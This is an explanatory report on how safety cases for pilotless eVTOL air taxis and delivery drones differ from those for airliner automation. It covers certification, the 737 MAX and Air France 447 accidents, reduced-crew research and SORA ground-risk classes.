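# Autonomy in eVTOL and small unmanned aircraft: how the safety case differs from airliner automation, and the role of human oversight

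## The aircraft, their operations and what a safety case is

Electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft (eVTOLs) take off and land like helicopters. Most are small passenger air taxis, still in development. Small drones are unmanned aircraft of the size companies use to deliver parcels or inspect power lines. The term "unmanned aircraft system" also covers the ground station and radio links. Many developers want to fly both kinds of aircraft over towns with no pilot on board, and often with nobody steering from the ground.

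Regulators accept a great deal of automation on airliners, where trained pilots in the cockpit can take over. Pilotless air taxis and delivery drones need a different safety argument. The main open question about these aircraft is what should replace the pilots in the cockpit, and how much of their role a person on the ground can fill.

### How they fly

eVTOL flights are short. The EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless eVTOL from the Chinese company EHang, has a range of 30 km, a flight time of up to 25 minutes and a top speed of 130 km/h, according to the maker's figures in *The flying taxi has been “five years away”* (Moran, 2026). An aircraft that flies for ten or twelve minutes at a time makes five or six takeoffs and landings per hour in the air, while an airliner on two-hour routes makes one every two hours. Airliners have most of their accidents during takeoff and landing, so safety figures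 per flight hour are not directly comparable between the two.

These aircraft also fly low, which leaves little time to respond to a failure. A drone that loses all lift at 80 m hits the ground in about four seconds, ignoring air resistance. An airliner that loses all its engines at cruising height can glide for about twenty minutes, which gives its crew time to act.

Batteries hold far less energy per kilogram than jet fuel, and hovering drains them several times faster than cruising on wings. An air taxi therefore cannot circle for half an hour waiting for a blocked landing pad to be cleared.

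People who have no part in the flight are close below, and the risk of hitting them is called the ground risk. The risk of colliding with another aircraft is called the air risk. The lack of a pilot on board matters here too, because pilots of small aircraft still avoid one another partly by looking out of the window. A drone operator who keeps the drone in sight can do some of that looking from the ground, but nobody can do it beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone directly.

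### Two illustrative aircraft

The table illustrates these differences with two invented aircraft, whose figures are plausible for those that companies are building.

| | Parcel drone | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Flies over | a suburb, 1,500 people per km² | a city, 5,000 people per km² |
| On board | a 2 kg parcel | up to four passengers, no pilot |
| Span | 2.5 m | 12 m |
| Takeoff mass | 12 kg | 2,200 kg |
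| Cruise | 90 km/h at 80 m | 200 km/h at 450 m |
| Usual flight | 6 km out and 6 km back, 10 minutes | 25 km one way, 12 minutes |
| Reserve on landing | 8 minutes of cruise | 10 minutes of cruise, or 3 of hover |
| Flights per aircraft per day | 30 | 15 |
| Hours per day, fleet of 20 | 100 | 60 |

At the customer's house, the drone hovers at 15 m instead of landing, lowers the parcel on a line and flies home. The air taxi makes 15 flights a day, which is the top of the range of 12 to 15 that EHang (2026) reported for the EH216-S with the help of a vehicle that cools its batteries between flights.

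At cruising speed the air taxi carries about 900 times the kinetic energy of the drone (3.4 million joules against 3,750). The drone can still kill someone it lands on, but because nobody is on board, its operator can sacrifice it to protect people on the ground. Ditching it in an empty field is a good outcome if the alternative is a school playground. The air taxi's operator can't sacrifice the aircraft without also endangering its passengers.

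### Automation, autonomy and remote piloting

Automation means carrying out tasks that people have specified beforehand, such as holding a height or flying to a given point. Autonomy means selecting actions without a person. The difference is easiest to see when something goes wrong, such as when the parcel drone loses its radio link. If the drone always flies straight home, that is automation. If its software compares the battery, the wind and the number of people below, and then picks one of three landing sites, it is selecting an action, which is autonomy. People wrote the selection software too, so the difference is one of degree, and companies use "autonomous" in their brochures for almost any point on the scale.

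A remote pilot is a person on the ground who is legally responsible for conducting a flight and can control the aircraft. A supervisor, also on the ground, watches one or more highly automated aircraft and intervenes with high-level commands, such as an order to land at the nearest alternate pad. According to Moran, the EH216-S has no controls in the cabin, so its passengers cannot take over, and a ground operations centre has a command link to it over a 5G mobile network.

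Conversely, an aircraft can fly itself with a pilot aboard. *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), from the trade publication Aviation International News (AIN), reports that the air taxi developer Joby Aviation sent an automated Cessna across the United States in 2026 with a safety pilot who, according to the company, touched nothing on the eastbound crossing.

Whether an aircraft uses machine learning is a separate question from how autonomous it is. The parcel drone could fly its entire route on satellite positioning and hand-written control laws, with no learned component. A fully piloted aircraft could carry a neural network that picks out the runway in a camera image and shows it to the crew. Using machine learning changes what evidence a developer can offer. Engineers can check hand-written code against its specification line by line. A network that learned from examples has no such specification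 of its inner workings, so the evidence has to come from the training data and from tests.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The evidence consists of tests, analyses and service records. The argument consists of the reasons for thinking that this evidence establishes the claim, and is the part people most often leave out.

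For the parcel drone, a very small safety case for the ground risk might run to five lines:

1. Claim: delivery flights by this drone over this suburb, by day and in winds below 10 m/s, are acceptably safe for people on the ground.
2. Argument: the drone injures someone below only if it falls, hits a person and hits hard enough to injure. Each is unlikely, so all of them together are very unlikely.
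3. Evidence on falling: records of 20,000 flight hours with this model, including all failures.
4. Evidence on hitting a person: a map of how many people are outdoors along the route at each hour.
5. Evidence on injury: drop tests of the drone under its parachute.

Writing the argument out like this lets a reviewer challenge it. Suppose the parachute needs 30 m to open. It then works in cruise, at 80 m, but fails during delivery, when the drone hovers at 15 m over a garden whose owner may well have come out to fetch the parcel. The drop tests are still valid, but they do not cover the part of the flight where someone is most likely to be standing underneath. The operator could narrow the claim (no delivery while anyone is in the garden) or find new evidence, for example that the drone is light and soft enough to fall on someone from 15 m without causing serious harm.

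The second line multiplies small probabilities, which is only sound if the events are independent or if the later figures already allow for the earlier event. A hot Saturday afternoon may both strain the batteries and bring more people into their gardens. If so, failures are more likely when more people are outside, and an average over the year understates the risk.

A safety case also depends on where the aircraft flies. The same drone would need a different safety case to fly over a football crowd. The FAA, the US regulator, applies this reasoning in its proposed rule for BVLOS flights. According to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal sorts flights over people into five categories by population density, with tighter restrictions at higher densities, and prohibits flights over concerts, sporting events and crowded parks.

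A certificate records an authority's decision that a design, factory, aircraft or company meets its rules. The safety case is the reasoning that should justify that decision, though not every authority asks for a document by that name.

### The authorities

Four bodies matter most for these aircraft:

- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the civil aviation rules of the United States and certifies aircraft, operators and pilots.
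- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the EU and drafts its common aviation rules.
- The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) regulates and certifies civil aviation in China.
- The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) is a group of national authorities that publishes recommendations without legal force. Its best-known product is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method used in Europe and elsewhere to set safety requirements for a drone operation.

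### What flies as of December 2026

China has gone furthest with pilotless passenger flight. The EH216-S holds a type certificate (for the design), a production certificate (for manufacturing it) and a standard airworthiness certificate (for the individual aircraft). In March 2025 two companies, one in Guangzhou and one in Hefei, also obtained operator certificates for flying people in it, but the operations they may fly are very limited. Moran describes flights that carry one passenger, hover and circle inside a designated zone, and land on the pad they left from.

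Neither site has approval to sell tickets to the public. In its March 2026 results release, EHang expected commercial operations to start that month. By June, its first-quarter release was describing "routine internal trial commercial operations" ahead of public ticket sales. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) recounts that in mid-July a reporter for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily found that people could book a flight experience in Hefei through a phone app, but that the centre was still in trial operation, without approval for public ticket sales. In a late-August release, EHang said the trials had lasted 17 months, called the timing of approval uncertain and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The standard company description at the end of that release still describes the aircraft as "commercially operated", which may explain why some press reports say tickets are on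 sale.

The March start had already slipped by early June, when EHang was still working with the CAAC to meet additional operational and safety requirements. In late June a piloted light-sport aircraft had a major accident in China. Regulators then became more cautious about the whole low-altitude industry, as Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also reported, and this further delayed EHang's pilotless aircraft. EHang can complete its own paperwork and still wait, because permission to carry paying passengers also depends on how much risk the authority is willing to accept at the time. Around the start of October, Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* still described an "indefinite regulatory stall at home".

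The aircraft's total flying time is harder to establish, and the figures here all come from EHang. The company reports nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series in 23 countries. If each lasted 25 minutes, the aircraft's maximum, they would total about 42,000 hours, which fourteen airliners flying 3,000 hours each would log in a year. The true figure is probably much lower. In June the company reported more than 3,000 flights without an accident for the two certified operators combined. Three months later, one of its executives cited over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei alone, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). Either the pace rose steeply over the summer or the two figures count different things.

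In the United States, no eVTOL has FAA type certification, with or without a pilot, and AIN's review of the year found that nobody bought an air taxi ticket in 2026. The rules are less of an obstacle than they once were. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page states that the agency has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. Joby's S4, one of the best-known piloted designs, carries a pilot and four passengers at up to 322 km/h. A federal pilot programme lets manufacturers fly real missions before certification, and electric and hybrid aircraft in the programme have carried medicines, disaster-response gear and a pig heart. The programme's first flights with nobody aboard came in late August, when the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo eVTOL, in Louisiana.

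Wisk Aero, whose board chair is a Boeing executive, is the American company most committed to air taxis with no pilot on board. Its Generation 6 air taxi is in flight testing. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) reported in January that the first flight, in California, consisted of a vertical takeoff, a hover and stabilised manoeuvres. Tests of higher speeds and of the transition between hovering and cruising were to follow. Wisk has applied to the FAA for a type certificate and plans to have each supervisor on the ground oversee several aircraft. It cites more than 1,750 test flights, but it made those with five earlier generations of aircraft, so they are better evidence of the company's experience than of this design's performance.

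Delivery drones, by contrast, already serve paying customers and routinely bring hot meals to homes in parts of the United States. Around Dallas, two competing companies, Wing and Flytrex, have shared the same airspace since May 2025. These operations rely on exceptions to the general rules. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, written in August 2025, quoted an industry executive on "the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions" and reported that only about 240 operators had BVLOS permission, while the FAA's commercial register listed more than 430,000 drones. The general rule that would replace these waivers and exemptions is not yet final.

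### Part 108

That rule is Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025 to make BVLOS drone flights routine. It would cover package delivery, farming, surveying, public safety and similar work at or below 400 feet (122 m), with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) including their load. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, and higher-risk ones a certificate, which involves a fuller review. Manufacturers would show that they meet industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate, and the staff who oversee the flights would not need a pilot certificate. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, says the rule could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The proposal excludes passenger flights, so the air taxi would still need ordinary certification.

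Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that on 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had held it since 10 July. The final text may differ from the proposal, particularly in its right-of-way rules, on which the FAA reopened public comment in January.

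## How the safety case for airliner automation depends on pilots

Autopilots fly airliners for most of a normal flight, and at suitably equipped airports they can land them too. The safety case for this automation has five premises:

1. System failures that could destroy the aircraft are extremely improbable.
2. Developers build the software to written requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one of them.
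3. Two trained pilots notice and handle whatever still goes wrong.
4. Air traffic controllers and collision-avoidance equipment keep aircraft apart.
5. Millions of hours in service expose the errors that designers and regulators missed.

Regulators do not publish this argument as a list, but each of its five premises corresponds to something they require or rely on. Only one premise is explicitly about the pilots, but the other four also involve them, so an engineer cannot remove that premise and leave the rest unchanged.

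### Failure classes and the figure of one in a billion

To certify an airliner, engineers list its failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all airspeed readings, regardless of cause. They classify each condition by its effects, and its class limits how often it may occur. The classes below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on airliner systems.

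| Class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on the pilots | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
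| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure's severity is defined partly by its effect on the pilots. A failure that keeps the crew busy but leaves them in control may be classed as major. With nobody on board to deal with it, the same failure could be classed as catastrophic, and its permitted rate would then be 10,000 times lower.

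The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. It therefore allowed all system failures together a budget of one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft to check that total proved impractical. The authority assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

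- 1 in 1 million × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million, for all system failures together
- 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion, for each catastrophic failure condition

The figure of 100 failure conditions was assumed rather than counted. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour also applies to each failure condition separately, a detail that press accounts tend to omit. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years logs 75 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet over that time. A hundred such conditions would cause seven or eight accidents on average. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same limit to eVTOLs that carry passengers over congested areas.

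Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure by combining the probabilities of separate failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the accident also requires a second failure that occurs once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives one in a billion per hour. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. This is why airliners carry duplicate sensors, computers and hydraulic systems.

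### Software and development assurance

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, but a software error is present from the start and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. The FAA accepts that developers cannot test every combination of inputs and states in a complex system, so it examines the developers' processes instead. This approach, called development assurance, requires more rigorous development when the effects of a malfunction would be worse.

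The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. Developers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones and write code to meet those. They keep records linking each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code to a requirement, so they can find missing functions and code that has no purpose.

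Higher levels also require more thorough testing. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code raises the panels that slow an aircraft on the runway only if the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. The developer needs one test with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false.

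This method finds code that departs from its requirements, but it is much weaker at finding requirements that are wrong. It also depends on engineers classifying failures correctly, because the class sets the level. If they class a failure as only major because they expect the pilots to deal with it, the software that could cause it gets less scrutiny.

### How certification counts the pilots

Certification engineers may count on the crew to correct a failure, but they must first check that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the FAA lets the engineers assume the crew will complete the corrective action. The calculation includes no probability of pilot error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate one.

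The safety calculation assumes that the crew always responds correctly. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilots respond correctly. If they get it wrong one time in a hundred, the fault causes an accident once every 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. To stay within the limit, crews would have to respond correctly in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

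### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, which countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS measured that angle with a single sensor. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

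Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, says Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the tail stabiliser's movement, counter it at once and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The assumed response time was three seconds, based on FAA guidance, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots never faced the other warnings that such a fault sets off.

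In service, crews faced several warnings at once. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew discussed the switches that cut power to the tail's trim motor and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

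A different Lion Air crew had landed the first of these aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian investigators, describes how an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut the power to the trim motor, restored it, and cut it again when the nose dropped. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. Afterwards the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the shaking control column, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore had an incomplete account of the fault when he released the aircraft for its last flight.

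The three crews responded in three different ways, so a prompt and correct response could not be taken for granted. But three flights are too few to estimate a rate of pilot error, and the crew that succeeded had a third pilot to help. The design also gave the pilots a harder task than the rules are meant to allow. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded a function that one faulty sensor could trigger. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on a quick response from pilots examine all the alerts the pilots might face at the time. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which followed an instruction from Congress, puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times.

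The designer of a pilotless air taxi cannot class a failure as major on the assumption that the crew will handle it. Removing the pilots makes the analysis more realistic in that one respect, but it also removes the kind of intervention that saved the earlier Lion Air flight.

### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic. Its speed probes had become blocked, and the automation abruptly handed control to the crew. According to the NTSB's summary of the French investigation, the failure messages appeared one after another, and the crew could not quickly use them to diagnose the blocked probes or identify the right procedure. The French investigators recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases.

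This finding is evidence against relying on pilots to take over from automation at any moment. They need time and clear information to work out what has happened, and a sudden handover gives them little of either. The finding does not establish that a better warning would have saved the flight. It also does not support flying without pilots, because the automation could no longer handle the situation when the crew took over. A pilotless air taxi with blocked speed probes would have nobody on board to take over, so it would need another way to estimate its speed, or a way to land without knowing it.

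### Accidents that pilots prevent

Defenders of the two-pilot cockpit reply that accident reports give a lopsided picture. Investigators study the flights on which the crew failed, but when a crew handles a fault and lands safely, there is usually no more than a log entry.

Figures on such rescues are scarce, but KNKT cites one set from Boeing's records. Between 2001 and 2018, Boeing 737 crews reported 27 cases in which the stall warning shook the control column during or shortly after takeoff. They turned back in 18 cases, diverted to the nearest airport in three and continued to their destination in five, including the earlier Lion Air flight; the outcome of the other case is unknown. A false stall warning is distracting and alarming, but most of these crews handled it by routinely deciding to land.

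The figures only partly support the reply. Most false stall warnings are much easier to survive than a false warning combined with MCAS, and an automated system might have ignored some of them. Pilots also cause accidents. A 2002 joint FAA-industry study cited by the NTSB found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. To work out pilots' net effect on safety, researchers would need to count the accidents that pilots prevent as carefully as investigators count crashes. Without that count, the developer of a pilotless aircraft has to replace pilots' work without a full list of what it includes.

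### One pilot awake in cruise

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two, with one sleeping during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, and commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared the two arrangements in scenarios including an engine failure, a fire, a sick passenger and an unconscious pilot. It drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flying and failures. Pilots in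 the experiments flew alone for up to two and a half hours, including the time to wake and brief the other pilot. Current guidance allows a pilot to nap at the controls for at most 45 minutes.

The main difficulties were these:

- **Incapacitation.** In an experiment from 1971, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of it, and manufacturers gave no details of the systems they were developing.
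- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Sleep inertia.** Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up and put on a mask.
- **Cross-checking.** One pilot, alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error came to light only when the other pilot returned.

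Some results were more favourable. Workload stayed comfortable during the quiet periods, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But few crews took part in the engine fire test, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the arrangement is dangerous. EASA's own conclusion, quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), applies only to current cockpit designs. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that the agency had paused its work on new rules until cockpits have better systems for managing workload and monitoring the pilot's health. EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Aviacionline's *EASA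 Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes EASA as saying that flying airliners with a single pilot throughout is "not foreseeable in the next decade". The international airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot at all. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the study also found no ready substitute for cross-checking.

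Even if one pilot is too few in cruise, it does not directly follow that having none is worse. An aircraft designed to fly without a pilot avoids fatigue, sleep inertia and incapacitation in the air, because these problems arise only when a cockpit depends on a person. It still needs cross-checking, however, because software can also choose the wrong place to land, and its developer has to provide some independent means of catching the error.

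### Automation as a backup for pilots

Garmin's Autoland backs up the pilot, reversing the usual arrangement. In an emergency, it can take over the aircraft, choose an airport and land. Garmin confirmed that the system was activated near Denver on 20 December 2025 and called this its first use in an actual emergency (quoted in Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

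The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Early reports said the pilots were incapacitated, but the operator corrected this and said they had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received the system only that February.

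The landing is good evidence that automation can bring a conventional aircraft down safely in a real emergency, but it is a single case, and two capable pilots were there to intervene. A backup also doesn't need to be as reliable as a system that flies every trip. Suppose an automatic landing system fails once in 100 landings. If pilots need it once in a million hours, it will fail when needed once in 100 million hours, and the other 99 times it may save everyone on board. The air taxi lands 15 times a day, so with the same system and no pilot, each aircraft would crash about once a week.

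### Separation and the service record

Controllers keep airliners apart mainly by instructing their crews. If that fails, collision-avoidance equipment on board detects the other aircraft's transponder and tells the pilots to climb or descend. This part of the crew's work is comparatively easy to automate. Rutten and colleagues assumed that aircraft with one pilot awake would fly the avoiding manoeuvre automatically. However, the equipment cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and several such aircraft may be nearby at low altitude.

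The service record lets engineers check their assumptions against experience. Where a system is too new to have a service record, the FAA expects extra caution in the analysis or the design. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies 10 million hours in a little over three years. At the rates given for the two illustrative aircraft, a fleet of 20 parcel drones would need about 270 years to fly that many hours, and a fleet of 20 air taxis more than 450. Somebody also has to notice what went wrong and report it. On airliners this is often the pilot, and the incomplete log entry in Jakarta shows how much can depend on the pilot's report. A pilotless aircraft can record far more data than a captain can write down, but its developer has to decide in advance what to record and which readings should keep the aircraft on the ground.

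### Which premises carry over

| Premise | Parcel drone | Pilotless air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | No. The drone may fail far more often, provided that it rarely hurts anyone below. | Partly. EASA plans to use the same figure, but engineers must reclassify every failure that a crew would have handled. |
| Developers build software to traceable requirements | Not necessarily to airliner standards. The proposed Part 108 relies on industry standards that the FAA accepts. | Yes for hand-written code. Learned functions need other evidence. |
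| Two trained pilots handle what remains | No, but the operator can sacrifice the drone. | No. Systems on board and a supervisor on the ground must do this work, and the supervisor depends on a radio link. |
| Controllers and equipment keep aircraft apart | Mostly no. Controllers do not separate most traffic at 80 m, and some of it has no transponder. | Partly. Controllers can direct it, but nobody on board can look out for helicopters and drones. |
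| A large service record exposes errors | Partly. Big delivery fleets gain hours quickly, and a crash with nobody on board costs less. | Not yet. Even the EH216 series has at most about 42,000 flight hours. |

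## Acceptable risk to passengers and to people on the ground

A regulator must define "rarely" with a number and a unit before it can require that a parcel drone rarely hurts people on the ground. The choice of unit matters because the same operation can look safe in one unit and dangerous in another.

### Three measures of risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, define it for someone who stays unprotected at one spot all year, so it does not depend on how many other people live nearby. Total yearly risk, which they call collective risk, is the expected number of deaths across an area in a year. Risk per flight hour is the expected number of deaths divided by the hours flown, so it stays the same however much an operator flies.

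The table compares two invented operations.

| | One drone surveying the same street | Delivery fleet over a large city |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours per year | 100 | 365,000 |
| Expected deaths per flight hour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.0365 |
| People underneath | 50 | 500,000 |
| Average individual risk per year | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 13.7 million |

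The fleet is ten times safer per flight hour than the survey drone, and each person under it faces a much lower risk than the residents of the surveyed street. But the fleet can be expected to kill 365 times as many people. The Netherlands limits individual risk to one in a million per year in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous plants. The survey drone would exceed that limit, while the fleet would easily meet it.

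### Passengers, customers and bystanders

Safety specialists call the crew of a flight the first party, the passengers the second, and people with no connection to the flight the third. In an airliner crash, most of the people at risk are on board. Whatever keeps the aircraft flying also protects the people below, so a safety case that concentrates on the occupants also covers people on the ground.

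A parcel drone has no occupants to protect. Jiang and colleagues count people who benefit directly from a drone flight as second parties, which would include the customer waiting for the parcel. The customer's next-door neighbour is a third party, who gains nothing from the flight, never agreed to it and cannot easily avoid it. This lack of consent is the main reason to set a separate limit on the risk to bystanders. If the drone hits an airliner, everyone on board is also a third party to the drone's flight.

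An air taxi puts both its passengers and people on the ground at risk, but only the passengers have agreed to the flight, and even they can't judge the battery or the software for themselves. According to Jiang and colleagues, JARUS guidance for certified unmanned aircraft classifies a failure as catastrophic if it could kill even one person, a lower threshold than for airliners.

### SORA's targets and steps

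Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), a drone operator's risk assessment must propose a level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. SORA is the usual way to do this. JARUS (2024) released version 2.5 in May of that year, and EASA adopted it for the EU in September 2025. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives three targets:

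- fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours;
- fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mostly keep themselves apart, which is mainly in uncontrolled airspace;
- fewer than one mid-air collision per billion flight hours where controllers keep aircraft apart, which is mainly in controlled airspace.

JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than crewed aircraft do, on the view that society already accepts that risk. Britain uses the same targets, and the UK CAA is working with JARUS on updated accident data, according to its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. But people may accept the present risk from aircraft because it is small and familiar, and they would not necessarily accept the same amount again from drones.

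An operator applies SORA in ten steps:

1. Describe the aircraft, the route, the crew and the procedures.
2. Find the ground risk class from the aircraft's size and speed and the population density below.
3. Lower that class by taking credit for mitigations, such as a parachute.
4. Find the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed traffic) to d (a great deal).
5. Lower that class where possible, for example by flying at quiet times.
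6. Provide a means of avoiding other aircraft that suits the remaining air risk.
7. Combine the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI.
8. Show that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas.
9. Meet up to 17 objectives on design, maintenance, training and procedures, more strictly at higher levels.
10. Assemble the evidence into a portfolio, which serves as the safety case.

The assurance level largely determines how demanding the approval process is. At levels I to III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At level IV, EASA has to verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does.

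### The ground risk classes

These are SORA's ground risk classes before any mitigation:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
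| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

An aircraft must be within its column's limits for both size and maximum speed. The parcel drone has a span of 2.5 m and cruises at 25 m/s. If its maximum speed is 30 m/s, it belongs in the 3 m column, and over a suburb with 1,500 people per km² it is in class 6.

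The air taxi, with a span of 12 m and a cruising speed of 56 m/s, belongs in the 20 m column. Its city has 5,000 people per km², just too many for the "under 5,000" row, so the air taxi is in class 9. An operation still above class 7 after mitigation is outside SORA, and its operator may need to use the certified category, where the aircraft, the operator and the crew need approvals much like those in crewed aviation. The calculation for the air taxi is only an illustration, because any flight carrying people is in the certified category, whatever its class.

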